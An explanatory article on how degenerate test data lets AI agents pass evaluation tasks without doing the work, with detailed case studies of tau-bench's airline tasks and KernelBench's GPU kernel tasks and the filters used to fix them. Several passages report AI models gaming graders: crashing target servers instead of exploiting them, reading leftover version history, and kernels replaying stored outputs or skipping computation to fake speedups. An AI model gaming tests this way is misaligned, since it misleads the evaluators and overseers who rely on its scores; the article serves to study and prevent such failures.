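# Degenerate data in AI agent evaluations: how to detect tasks that can be passed without doing the work

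## What degenerate test data is and why it inflates scores

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run shell commands, click through web pages or change rows in a database. Developers and independent testers measure what agents can do by giving them tasks in an artificial environment and counting how many they complete. A published collection of such tasks is called a benchmark. Because letting an untested agent deal with real customers is risky, designers usually fill the environment with invented customer records, files and simulated tools.

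Degenerate data is test data so empty, constant, small or tidy that an agent can complete a task without the ability the designers wanted to measure. "Degenerate" has its mathematical meaning here. A triangle whose three corners lie on one line, for example, is degenerate because it still fits the definition of a triangle but encloses no area.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Suppose a test asks an agent to handle a refund for a small online shop. A customer, Dana Reyes, has written that the kettle she ordered in March arrived cracked, and the agent is told to refund it. The agent works in a sandboxed copy of the shop's software. Before the test starts, a script loads the fixtures, which are the data the agent will work with. They contain 4,000 orders, including two kettle orders from Dana, one for $42 in March and one for $55 in May. The agent has one tool that searches the orders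 and another that refunds an order by its number and records the refund in a log once it has gone through. When the agent stops, a program called the verifier reads the log and passes the agent if the log contains exactly one refund to Dana, for $42. The agent's score is the share of tasks like this one that it passes.

Terms vary between sources. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the verifier the "grader" and the final state of the environment the "outcome". The outcome is separate from the agent's own report. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) divides a task into four parts: the instruction, the environment, a reference solution and the verifier. People often write these parts separately, and the parts then come to describe slightly different tasks, which Rana and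 Ivanov call artifact drift. Degenerate data is often a case of this drift. The instruction still asks for a search and a refund, but the fixtures no longer require one of them.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the soundness of an agent test into two conditions. A task has task validity if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target ability. An evaluation has outcome validity if the verifier returns a pass if and only if the agent really did the task. Together they form a chain:

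ability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing verdict

Both links must hold in both directions, so a task that nobody can solve also lacks task validity. Degenerate data mostly causes the opposite problem, which is that incapable agents can pass.

Outcome validity can fail with perfectly good data. ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives a case from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites: an agent gave the duration of a route as "45 + 8 minutes" and the verifier accepted it, although the right answer was 63 minutes. The fault there lay in the judging. In the shop as described above, both conditions hold tolerably well. (An agent that found Dana and then guessed between her two kettles would pass half the time, so a careful designer would give her more kettles.)

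### Five kinds of degeneracy

Five changes to the shop's data spoil the test, each in its own way. The instruction and the verifier stay as they are throughout.

Suppose someone built the fixtures from a copy of the database saved after a rehearsal, so that Dana's $42 refund is in the log before the agent starts. The starting state already satisfies the verifier. A null agent, a baseline that takes no action, now passes, and so does a careful agent that looks up the order, finds it refunded and stops. The verdict is correct in that the refund exists, but the task is no longer valid because reaching that state took no ability. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, describes an evaluator that checks a stage's conditions before asking for any action and passes the stage with zero steps if they already hold. That may be reasonable in a chain of stages, but such a pass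 gives no information about skill at that stage. In an airline simulation that Zhu and colleagues examined, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. They cite the case as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under two outcome checks in another, which suggests that the line between the two categories depends on whether "the task" means reaching a state or doing something to reach it.

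In the next change, the testers run the task for fifty customers, each with a separate database, but the script that writes the fixtures always inserts the disputed order first, under the number 1001. The correct answer is now the same for every input, so an agent that refunds order 1001 without reading anything passes all fifty times. Each refund is correct, so the test keeps outcome validity but loses task validity. Outcome validity fails instead when the agent has to write a program that should work on other inputs too, as in a set of GPU programming tasks whose correct output never changed. Zhu and colleagues mention the function relu, which returns zero for any negative number. If a tester uses only negative inputs, a program that always returns zero passes even though it is wrong.

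An environment that stays the same between runs can also inflate scores. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a "replay agent", which repeats the recorded actions of a frontier model's successful run without looking at the screen. Because the environment resets to the same state every time, the same clicks produce the same result, apart from small glitches, so the agent needs only one recorded success per task. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in five has about a 99% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts.

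In the third kind, the data cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. If both of Dana's kettles cost $42, an agent that refunds the May kettle, which works, leaves the same amount in the log as one that refunds the cracked kettle from March. The agent did the wrong thing and passed, so the test lacks outcome validity. The same verifier would have caught the mistake with the old prices. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar problem in a migration of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the behaviour of the old code with that of the new, and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. The original code produced no output on 11 of the first 20 test units. As a result, an empty migration, containing no code, outscored the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

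Some simulated tools report success whatever the agent does. For example, designers may give a refund tool a canned reply because imitating a payment service takes work. For any order number, the tool writes "refund to Dana Reyes confirmed, $42" to the log and leaves the orders and payments unchanged. The test then lacks outcome validity, because an agent can pass by sending the number of an order that does not exist, without any refund taking place. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) call this defect a Phantom Effect, meaning that the tool signals success without making the change stated in its description. It inflates the score only if the verifier relies on that signal. If the verifier read the orders table instead, every agent would fail. The canned reply also harms capable agents, because a working tool would reject a wrong number and give them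 a chance to correct it.

Last, the designers load only Dana's March order for a kettle instead of 4,000 orders. With no other orders to search through or confuse with hers, an agent that refunds the first record it sees will be right. The verdict is also right, so only task validity fails, and only for part of the task, since the agent must still call the refund tool correctly. The usual remedy is to add distractors, which are irrelevant records or files. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, uses a generator to add stale drafts, duplicate records and unrelated documents to the agent's workspace without changing the files the task needs. The agent then has to work out which file to rely on before it acts.

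### Leaks, tampering and honest simplification

Agents also pass tests undeservedly for reasons that have little to do with thin data. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. They divide the cheating they found into solution contamination, where a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. In at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal benchmark of attacks on software, models successfully gamed the grader by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

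In the shop example, a leak would be a forgotten file that lists the expected order numbers. Anthropic saw something close to this in its own tests, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left over from earlier trials. Tampering would be an agent writing its own line into the refund log or rewriting the verifier. Both problems can be fixed without changing the shop's orders. Once the file is deleted and the log is locked, the agent has to search again. These fixes don't help when the database holds a single order, because an agent can refund that order without searching and still follow its instructions exactly.

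A pass earned without doing the work makes a score misleading whether or not the model meant to cheat. A background page by NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, focuses on the evaluator's intent rather than on whether the model understood that it was taking a shortcut. By that standard, a pass on degenerate data is as misleading as a stolen answer. It is also harder to spot, because there is no suspicious behaviour for a reviewer to find.

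Every test environment leaves things out, and some simplifications are harmless. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification in a tool is benign exactly when the tool's interface discloses it. A comment in the source code does not count, because the agent never sees it. Suppose the instruction stated that no money will move and that the test grades only the refund request. If the verifier then checked the request itself, the canned confirmation would mislead nobody, and the test would fairly measure whether the agent can write a correct request.

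The rule covers what the agent reads, but people who read the score need the disclosure too. A shop with one order is a decent test of whether an agent can call a refund tool. The same data becomes degenerate when the test's designers present the result as evidence that the agent can find the right order among thousands. Whether data is degenerate therefore depends on what ability someone claims the test measures.

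### Why a high score cannot reveal the problem

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let *d* be the share of tasks that any agent passes for free, and *r* an agent's success rate on the remaining tasks. Its score is

*S* = *d* + (1 − *d*) *r*

A score of 65% could come from an agent with a 65% success rate on a sound benchmark, a 50% success rate on one where three in ten tasks are degenerate, or a 30% success rate on one where half are. The score alone can't separate these cases because it depends on both the agent's success rate and the share of degenerate tasks, *d*. Degenerate tasks also shrink the differences between agents. When *d* is 0.3, a real gap of 20 points becomes 14. The formula assumes that capable agents pass the degenerate tasks too, which is not certain when the way to pass is to do nothing.

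Low scores attract suspicion, but a score of 90% does not, because it looks like the result everyone hoped for. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more often broken than the model incapable. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) applies a validity screen to 125 command-line tasks that had no honest passes, because a vague instruction or a faulty reference solution can produce the same zero as a real lack of skill. When scores are high, the pattern across tasks can give a hint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

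In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose reading the logs, because a pass or fail omits the actions that produced it, so a real repair and a patch copied from the project's history look alike. Logs are good at exposing such copying. They are weaker against degenerate data, because a log records how one agent passed, not whether a much worse agent could have passed too. A strong agent in the one-order shop may search diligently, check the date and refund the order, and its log will look exemplary. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found this problem in a benchmark called AutoLab, where several agents did honest work on tasks whose scoring still had a shortcut open.

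What does help is to run an agent that ought to fail. *Beyond Leaderboards* turns this into a condition on any headline metric *f*:

*f*(null agent) + ε ≤ *f*(reference agent), with ε > 0

This is a low bar. A benchmark on which the null agent scores 38% and the reference agent 60% would easily pass. Rana and Ivanov set a stricter standard, that doing nothing should score zero, and it did on all 300 of their tasks in business-management software. Even a score of zero rules out only the faults that an agent can exploit by doing nothing. In the one-order shop, the null agent fails, as it should, but a different baseline, such as an agent that refunds the first order it finds, is needed to show that the task can be passed without searching.

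### Representativeness is a second question

Suppose the designers restore the shop's 4,000 orders, vary the prices and fix the refund tool, and the crude baselines now score close to zero. Passing the test now requires real work, but the tasks may still be unlike anything a deployed agent will meet. Perhaps most real customers give no date, ask for two things at once, or want an exchange.

People who measure computer performance have dealt with this problem for decades under the name of representativeness. A system's workload is the stream of jobs it has to handle, and *Workload Modeling for Performance Evaluation* (Feitelson, 2002) defines representativeness as the degree to which a modelled workload matches the one the system will encounter in practice. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The quantity that matters is the average of *m*(*a*,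 *s*), how well agent *a* does in situation *s*, over *P*<sub>deploy</sub>, the distribution of situations in real use. A benchmark draws its situations from another distribution, *P*<sub>bench</sub>, which is narrower and has cleaner tools and fewer rare events. The more the two distributions differ, the less reliable the score is as a guide to performance in real use. Invented environments are especially prone to this because their makers often work from fixed templates, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish two inferences, one from score to capability and another from capability to usefulness in the world.

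Test data taken from real use can still be unsuitable. Feitelson cites a three-month log from a NASA supercomputer in which 57% of the jobs ran a trivial command that prints the current directory, which staff used to check that the machine was working. Smith (2007), in *Workloads (Creation and Use)*, gives the example of using scientific programs to evaluate a machine that will spend most of its time on database queries. The programs are demanding, but they don't represent the work the machine will mostly do. For Smith, a workload is valid to the extent that it lets people correctly judge the feature they care about. For some purposes, it is enough that the design that does best in the test would also do best in practice.

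Test data can be representative and still degenerate. If most people who write to a shop have placed only one order, a test in which the customer has one order is quite representative, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the agent can pick the right order for a customer who has forty.

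## An airline simulation where doing nothing passed 38% of tasks

τ-bench, pronounced "tau-bench", is a test of customer-service agents that the company Sierra released in 2024. It has 50 tasks set at an airline and 115 set at an online shop. A null agent passed 19 of the airline tasks, which is more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o managed.

### How τ-bench grades a conversation

In each task, a language model plays the customer from a private script. The agent reads the airline's policy document, talks to the customer, and uses tools to look up or change records in a database. When the conversation ends, the verifier compares the database with a target state.

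In one task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel her booking and make a new one. Under the policy, customers cannot change a basic economy ticket, and they can cancel one only within 24 hours of buying it. The agent looks up Mia's reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that she bought at 18:00 on 14 May 2024. The simulated time is 15:00 on 15 May, 21 hours later, so the agent may cancel and rebook.

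The designers wrote an answer key for each task that lists the tool calls a correct agent would make. The verifier applies those calls to a fresh copy of the database to get the target state. Some tasks also list a piece of text that must appear in the agent's replies. Nothing else affects the grade, so the agent can word its messages as it likes and look up records in any order.

Now suppose Mia had bought the ticket a day earlier, and that no other rule, such as one about insurance, helps her. By 15:00 on 15 May, 45 hours have passed, so the policy forbids both the change and the cancellation. A good agent looks up the reservation, compares the dates and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. The answer key contains no changes either, so the target state is the same as the starting state. An agent that returns an empty message without reading anything also leaves the database in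 that state, so the verifier compares two identical databases and passes the agent.

### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues found this in July 2025 while auditing ten popular agent benchmarks. They used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no items about task validity, outcome validity and reporting quality. When an item indicated a fault, they ran an experiment to confirm it and measure its effect on scores.

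Zhu and colleagues' null agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while the GPT-4o agent had scored 35%. The null agent also passed 7 of the 115 shop tasks, or 6%. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed the whole database into the conversation, which scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. It passed one more airline task and four more shop tasks than the null agent because the required text in those tasks was short, such as "4", and the verifier only checked that it appeared somewhere.

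The null agent looks even better on pass^*k*, τ-bench's reliability measure, which is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task scores 50% for one attempt but about 6% for four. The null agent scores 38% for any *k* because it does the same thing every time.

Princeton University's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* lists 26 results for models released between January and August 2025, and 13 of them are below 38%. These scores don't prove that the models themselves are worse than doing nothing, because the same model can get very different results. OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting has one entry at 56% and another at 18%, presumably because the two used different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. In a talk about the audit, its co-author Daniel Kang said that doing nothing outperforms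 o4-mini-high, but this is true only of the 18% entry.

The problem is hard to see from τ-bench's checklist scores. Zhu and colleagues gave it all ten points for task validity, four of eight for outcome validity and six of thirteen for reporting. Only one checklist item explicitly mentions an agent that does nothing. It is in the reporting group, and a benchmark earns the point if its makers publish the score of a trivial agent. Nine of the ten benchmarks did not earn that point.

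The checklist seems most useful when an item requires someone to run a test. For example, one item requires an automatic solver that shows the tasks are set up correctly. While addressing it for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications, Zhu and colleagues ran trial attacks and noticed that agents always succeeded at one kind. The agents were supposed to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could reach that server directly from the same network. Success rates fell by 10% once the testers blocked direct access.

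### Repairs to the answer keys

The audit gave τ-bench one point for manually checked answers and another for having a single correct final state per task. Five months later, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) contradicted both findings in *SABER*. They reviewed every task by hand and found wrong answer keys and tasks with several acceptable outcomes. One key accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags.

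By their estimate, such errors capped airline scores at about 70%. A perfect agent would therefore have passed about 35 tasks, only 16 more than an agent that did nothing.

Some of the errors let the null agent pass. In three airline tasks the answer key was empty, although the customer should have received a cancellation, a change of dates or a new booking. Because the key required an unchanged database, the null agent passed these tasks and any agent that did the job failed. Zhu and colleagues say the 19 tasks that the null agent passed were intentionally unsolvable, but some were probably mistakes.

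Correcting a key can also let the null agent pass a task it used to fail. In another task, the original key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer did not want to do. The corrected key correctly contains two lookups and no certificate, so the null agent now passes if the verifier compares only databases.

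Cuadron and colleagues released their corrected tasks as τ-bench Verified, and the corrections moved GPT-5 from last to first among three models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected ones, GPT-5 scored 78.9%, Claude 72.1% and Qwen 58.5%. In 31 of the 50 original airline tasks, the customer's script had been too vague, for example asking to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file. The new version has clearer scripts as well as corrected answer keys, and the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

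Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes another repair, a subset of 26 tasks that leaves out the 24 with known faults. The best agent scored 83.1% on it. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the null agent's 19 passes are among the 26. If all of them were, doing nothing would score 73%.

Sierra's successor benchmark, τ²-bench, at first kept the faulty airline and shop tasks. The project page *tau2 bench* now lists more than 75 task fixes, based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues, as part of a third version. Sierra's *tau3-bench* has 375 tasks in four domains, including the airline. A score for "τ-bench airline" can therefore refer to at least four different sets of tasks. The fixes correct expected actions, unclear instructions and impossible constraints, which makes the answer keys more accurate. But when the agent should refuse a request,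 the correct key still contains no database changes, so a verifier that only compares databases cannot distinguish a refusal from doing nothing.

### Why subtracting 38% can mislead

A tempting remedy is to leave the tasks alone and correct the score. If *f* is the null agent's score, known as the floor, and *S* is the score of a real agent, the corrected score is

(*S* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For an agent that scores 50%, this gives (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.19. The agent passed 25 tasks, including 19 that it could have passed by doing nothing, so it passed 6 of the other 31.

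The calculation assumes that the agent passed all 19 free tasks. A null agent does, but a real agent may grant a forbidden refund, which changes the database and fails the task. It may also fail by doing the right thing where the key is wrong. If *q* is the agent's pass rate on the free tasks and *r* its pass rate on the rest, its score is

*S* = *f q* + (1 − *f*) *r*

The correction gives *r* only when *q* is 1. The table shows three invented agents that all score 50%, next to the null agent.

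| Agent | Passed of the 19 free tasks | Passed of the other 31 | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 19 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 38% | 0% |
| Cautious agent | 19 (100%) | 6 (19%) | 50% | 19% |
| Middling agent | 10 (53%) | 15 (48%) | 50% | 19% |
| Compliant agent | 2 (11%) | 23 (74%) | 50% | 19% |

The compliant agent is much better than the cautious one at changing bookings, and much worse at following the rules. An airline would want to know both, but the corrected score doesn't show either. The formula also gives weak agents meaningless scores. It turns the lowest result on the Princeton leaderboard, 10% for an entry using DeepSeek R1, into −45%. That agent passed five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Those tasks required no particular text, so it presumably failed them by changing the database.

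Reporting the two groups separately avoids the problem without any assumption about *q*. It also requires no extra testing, because the testers already have a result for every task. The groups are small, so one task moves the first rate by five percentage points, and a wrong answer key will still put a task in the wrong group. Even so, readers can see from the rates of 100% and 0% that the null agent never completed a booking.

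### Running the verifier before the agent

Designers can find tasks that pass when an agent does nothing without running an agent. They load the fixtures, run the verifier on the untouched database with an empty conversation, and flag every task that passes. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, this check would have flagged the same 19 that the do-nothing agent passed.

The check matters more when software generates the tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (May 2026) presents DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 simulated phone apps with over 3.2 million configurations. Each configuration combines a task with a set of app data, a visual theme and a starting screen. Some combinations are bound to be pointless, such as a task to switch on the hallway light when the app data already has it on. Nobody could check millions of combinations by hand, so the designers run automatic filters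 before testing any agent. One filter excludes every configuration in which the task is already complete at the start, and another removes impossible tasks, such as a bank transfer from an account with too little money.

Excluding flagged tasks makes sense when every task is supposed to change something. In τ-bench it would remove the deliberate refusals along with the mistakes. The remaining 31 tasks would contain hardly any requests that the agent should turn down completely, and the compliant agent's score in the table would rise from 50% to 74%. For a benchmark like this, it is better to review each flagged task. The designers should correct the answer key if it is wrong, but if the right response is to change nothing, they should keep the task and find another way to grade it.

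Checking the starting state also misses some faults that a baseline agent would reveal. Zhu and colleagues found that in WebArena, the set of website tasks, a language model acting as judge accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer was "N/A". The fault was in the judge, so checking the websites' data would not have found it. Such a check would also have missed the agent that passed extra τ-bench tasks by printing the whole database.

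### Testing whether an agent can refuse

Refusing forbidden requests is a skill that a customer service test should include. An airline could lose a lot of money if its agent refunded every ticket on request. Agents often fail the refusal tasks in τ-bench, so those tasks do measure something. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of database changes an agent made with the number in a successful run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, whereas a difference of one lookup cut them by 19%. Part of that gap exists because the verifier ignores lookups, but the result fits the idea that knowing when to act is a large part of the job.

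When an agent fails a task that calls for a refusal, it has usually changed something it should have left alone. A pass is harder to interpret, because the agent may have checked the booking and applied the rule, or it may have given up, crashed or never started.

One way to separate these cases is to give every forbidden request an allowed twin. Mia's two bookings would work well. Her script is the same in both, and only the purchase date in the database differs. The agent gets credit for the pair only if it rebooks her in the 21-hour case and declines in the 45-hour case. A null agent fails the first and an agent that grants every request fails the second, so both score zero. Guessing doesn't help much. If an agent ignores the date and acts with probability *p*, its chance of being right both times is at most

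*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/4

even if it carries out the rebooking perfectly. The drawback is that a pair can also fail because the agent understood the rule but booked the wrong flight. Designers should therefore report the two halves as well as the pair, and they need to write twice as many tasks.

The designers could also require the agent to explain its refusal, since τ-bench can already check for a piece of text in the agent's replies. It would be better to check for the time Mia bought her ticket, which the agent has to look up, than for "24 hours", which an agent could recite to everyone as part of the policy. An agent that prints the whole database would still pass, so a person, or a language model whose accuracy the designers have tested, would have to judge whether the reply gives a reason.

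Evaluators could also check that the agent opened the reservation before declining. On the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend measuring the process alongside the outcome. This check would catch the null agent, but not an agent that opens the reservation and ignores the date.

The simplest fix may be to add a tool that files a refusal with the reservation number and a reason. The target database would then differ from the starting one, and the existing verifier could grade the task without reading the conversation. An agent that refused everybody for the same reason would still sometimes be right, so each refusal task would still need a twin in which the request is allowed.

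## GPU programming tasks whose correct output never changed

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. They run small programs called kernels, and a faster kernel makes an AI system cheaper to run. KernelBench is the usual test of whether AI models can write good kernels. Its tasks require a working program instead of a change to a database, but they had a flaw similar to the one that let idle agents pass some τ-bench tasks. In some KernelBench tasks, the correct output was the same for every input the verifier tried, so a program that just returned that output passed. It also ran extremely fast because it had nothing to compute.

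### How KernelBench grades a program

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks. Each one gives the agent a short module written in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for AI. The module takes one or more tensors (arrays of numbers) and returns another. The agent has to write a faster replacement that returns the same output. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred contain a short sequence of operations, and the last 50 are whole neural networks.

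The verifier runs both versions on five random inputs, all of the same shape, compares the outputs, and then times both versions. The main score is the share of tasks in which the replacement is correct and faster than the original. In February 2025 the best models achieved this on fewer than 20% of all tasks.

Two correct programs can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. The verifier therefore accepts a new output *ŷ* in place of the original *y* if

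|*y* − *ŷ*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 |*ŷ*|

for every number in the tensor. The first 0.01 is an absolute tolerance, which means that it stays the same however small the correct numbers are.

### Three ways to pass with a constant

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For *n* numbers, the share of number *i* is

softmax(*x*)<sub>*i*</sub> = e^(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (e^(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + e^(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>))

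Suppose a task asks for the mean of these *n* shares. They add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/*n*. For a list of four numbers, a program that returns 0.25 without reading them is always right. A good engineer would make the same simplification. Passing the program is the correct verdict, so the test has outcome validity, but it lacks task validity because noticing an identity is a different skill from writing a fast kernel.

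A program that returns only zeros can pass even when zeros are the wrong answer. Softmax turns 1,000 numbers into shares that average 0.001. Unless a few of the numbers are much larger than the rest, every share is below 0.01 and the verifier accepts a tensor of zeros. The correct shares add up to 1, so accepting zeros is a clear failure of outcome validity.

Averages over large inputs cause a similar problem. For example, one task might compute the mean squared difference between two tensors, each with a million random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The expected result is 2, and the actual result typically differs from it by only about 0.003. If the test allows an error of 0.03, a program that always returns 2 will pass practically every time, although it would be wrong for almost any real data.

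### METR's filters

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, checked the tasks before using them. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) describes three filters.

The range filter removes a task if its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR did this because rounding errors are likely to obscure real differences at that scale. A tensor of zeros also passes in that range, so the filter catches tasks like the long softmax.

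The seed filter runs the original module on several sets of random inputs and removes the task if the output barely changes. Otherwise, an agent could store the answer from one run and return it in the next. The filter catches tasks that output the mean of a softmax, as well as averages that converge to a fixed value as the input grows.

The axis filter removes tasks whose output tensor is nearly constant along a whole dimension. If an output has 1,000 identical rows, a program can compute one of them and copy it 999 times, which makes the task unrealistically easy to speed up.

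METR's review also caught two other kinds of task. In one, the module applied a function outside its useful range. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so relu(*x* − 2) returns zero for every *x* below 2. In the other, a recurrent network kept its memory between calls, which METR fixed by making the memory an explicit input. METR also fixed some averaging tasks by varying the spread of the random numbers. If their standard deviation is *s*, the mean squared difference is about 2*s*², and a program has to read the data to estimate *s*.

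The filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks. KernelBench's makers later gave the number as 43. METR warned that some of the tasks it kept were probably still flawed.

### What the repairs fixed and missed

Later in 2025, the benchmark's makers at Stanford announced a revised version in the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They replaced tasks on METR's list only when they could find no way to fix them, and they kept some because real systems do the same thing. A classifier, for example, reduces a large tensor to a few numbers, and a filter that looks only at the output can't distinguish this from a badly designed task.

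Many repairs changed the order of operations. One kind of task averaged a tensor to a single number and then applied softmax, which always gives 1. The lab also wrote a function that draws test inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones, but users have to switch it on, and the standard tests still draw from one distribution.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three remaining tasks whose output is zero for every input. One sets all positive numbers to zero and then all negative numbers to zero. Another takes the largest number in each row and subtracts the average of that one number, which is the number itself, leaving zero. An agent that notices this can return zeros and record a speedup of 30 to 200 times.

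Zhang and colleagues used an automatic detector to confirm that only three tasks had a correct output that never changed. The detector runs a task's original module with three random seeds under each of four kinds of input, and flags the task if the output is always the same. It doesn't need an agent, so a benchmark's makers could easily run it on every task before release.

All-zero outputs also continued to pass some tasks where they were wrong. By September 2026, KernelBench had a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers but still used 0.01 for 16-bit ones. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) checked 60 single-operation tasks and found that a tensor of zeros passed four of them at 16 bits and two at 32 bits. One was softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, where a typical correct output is 0.0000025, far below even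 the tighter tolerance.

Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments had passed this way. One cut each row into blocks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each block separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the team believed it was their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of the output and scored a 283-fold speedup. The first draft of the team's own benchmark for recommender systems also had a task with almost the same fault.

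Relative error is a better measure than absolute error when the correct numbers are small. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) criticised the absolute tolerance of 0.01 and required 99% of the output numbers to be within 1% of the correct value. A tensor of zeros is 100% off and fails. But relative error can become huge when a correct value is zero or close to it. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' early checks, this made three correct kernels look wrong by a factor of 100 billion. They avoided the problem by dividing the size of the total error by the size of the whole output. They also check known properties of the answer, such as that the rows of a softmax add up to 1.

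### Timing and the limits of the hardware

Small inputs can also hide improvements in speed, because starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, however little work it then does. The original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. If 0.010 milliseconds of this was start-up time, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would finish in 0.0115 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.13. In the revised version of KernelBench, the input is much larger and the task takes 6.97 milliseconds, so the same improvement would give a speedup of almost exactly 2. The lab aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on all the tasks in the first two levels.

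Larger inputs make some of the earlier problems worse. Softmax shares shrink as rows get longer, and an average varies less as it covers more numbers. Anyone who enlarges a task should therefore run the range and seed filters again.

The lab also recommends comparing each result with the shortest time the hardware would allow. If a task needs *F* arithmetic operations and has to move *B* bytes, a GPU that performs *P* operations and moves *W* bytes per second needs at least

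*t*<sub>min</sub> = max(*F*/*P*, *B*/*W*)

because it can do both at once. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes 0.029 milliseconds. The limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in 0.1 milliseconds can't have done the full multiplication.

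This check is good at exposing kernels that skip the work. Agarwal and colleagues investigated the 283-fold speedup only because it was physically impossible. METR discarded one solution that was far too fast and concluded that the solution had probably requested blank memory and received the block that still held the reference answer. But the check can't catch a wrong kernel that runs at a believable speed, such as the softmax that worked in blocks of 1,024 and had a claimed speedup of just 1.74.

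*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores kernels against hardware limits, so agents aren't rewarded just for beating a slow original implementation. It still rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). In 67 of these, the kernel saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during the timed runs. This works only if the timed runs repeat an input the kernel has already processed.

Input values can also affect the timing, even if the kernel does all the work. A chip uses power when its transistors switch, and they switch less often on zeros or repeated values than on random numbers. Patterned inputs therefore lower a GPU's power draw. A GPU slows its clock when it reaches its power limit, so the same kernel may run faster on patterned inputs than on real data.

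### How much filtering changed the scores

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their agent achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels, and 1.49x after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

Most of the drop can't be attributed to degenerate data, because most of the excluded tasks were removed for another reason. Lange and colleagues used filters inspired by METR's but added one in which a language model judged the PyTorch original. They excluded nearly 90 tasks, and about 60 of those had passed every numerical check and were removed only because the model judged the original to be inefficient or to contain redundant steps. One such task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix in full, although scaling each row gives the same result.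 The agent's kernel scaled the rows and was 51 times as fast. The inefficient original inflated that speedup, but the kernel still did the required computation.

Another excluded task really was degenerate. It ended with a softmax over a single number, which is always 1, so the agent's kernel returned a hard-coded 1 and ran 124 times as fast as the original. If 3.13 is an ordinary average over 200 tasks, this speedup contributes about 0.6 to it. METR uses the geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, so a single result of 124 would raise its score by only about 2.4%.

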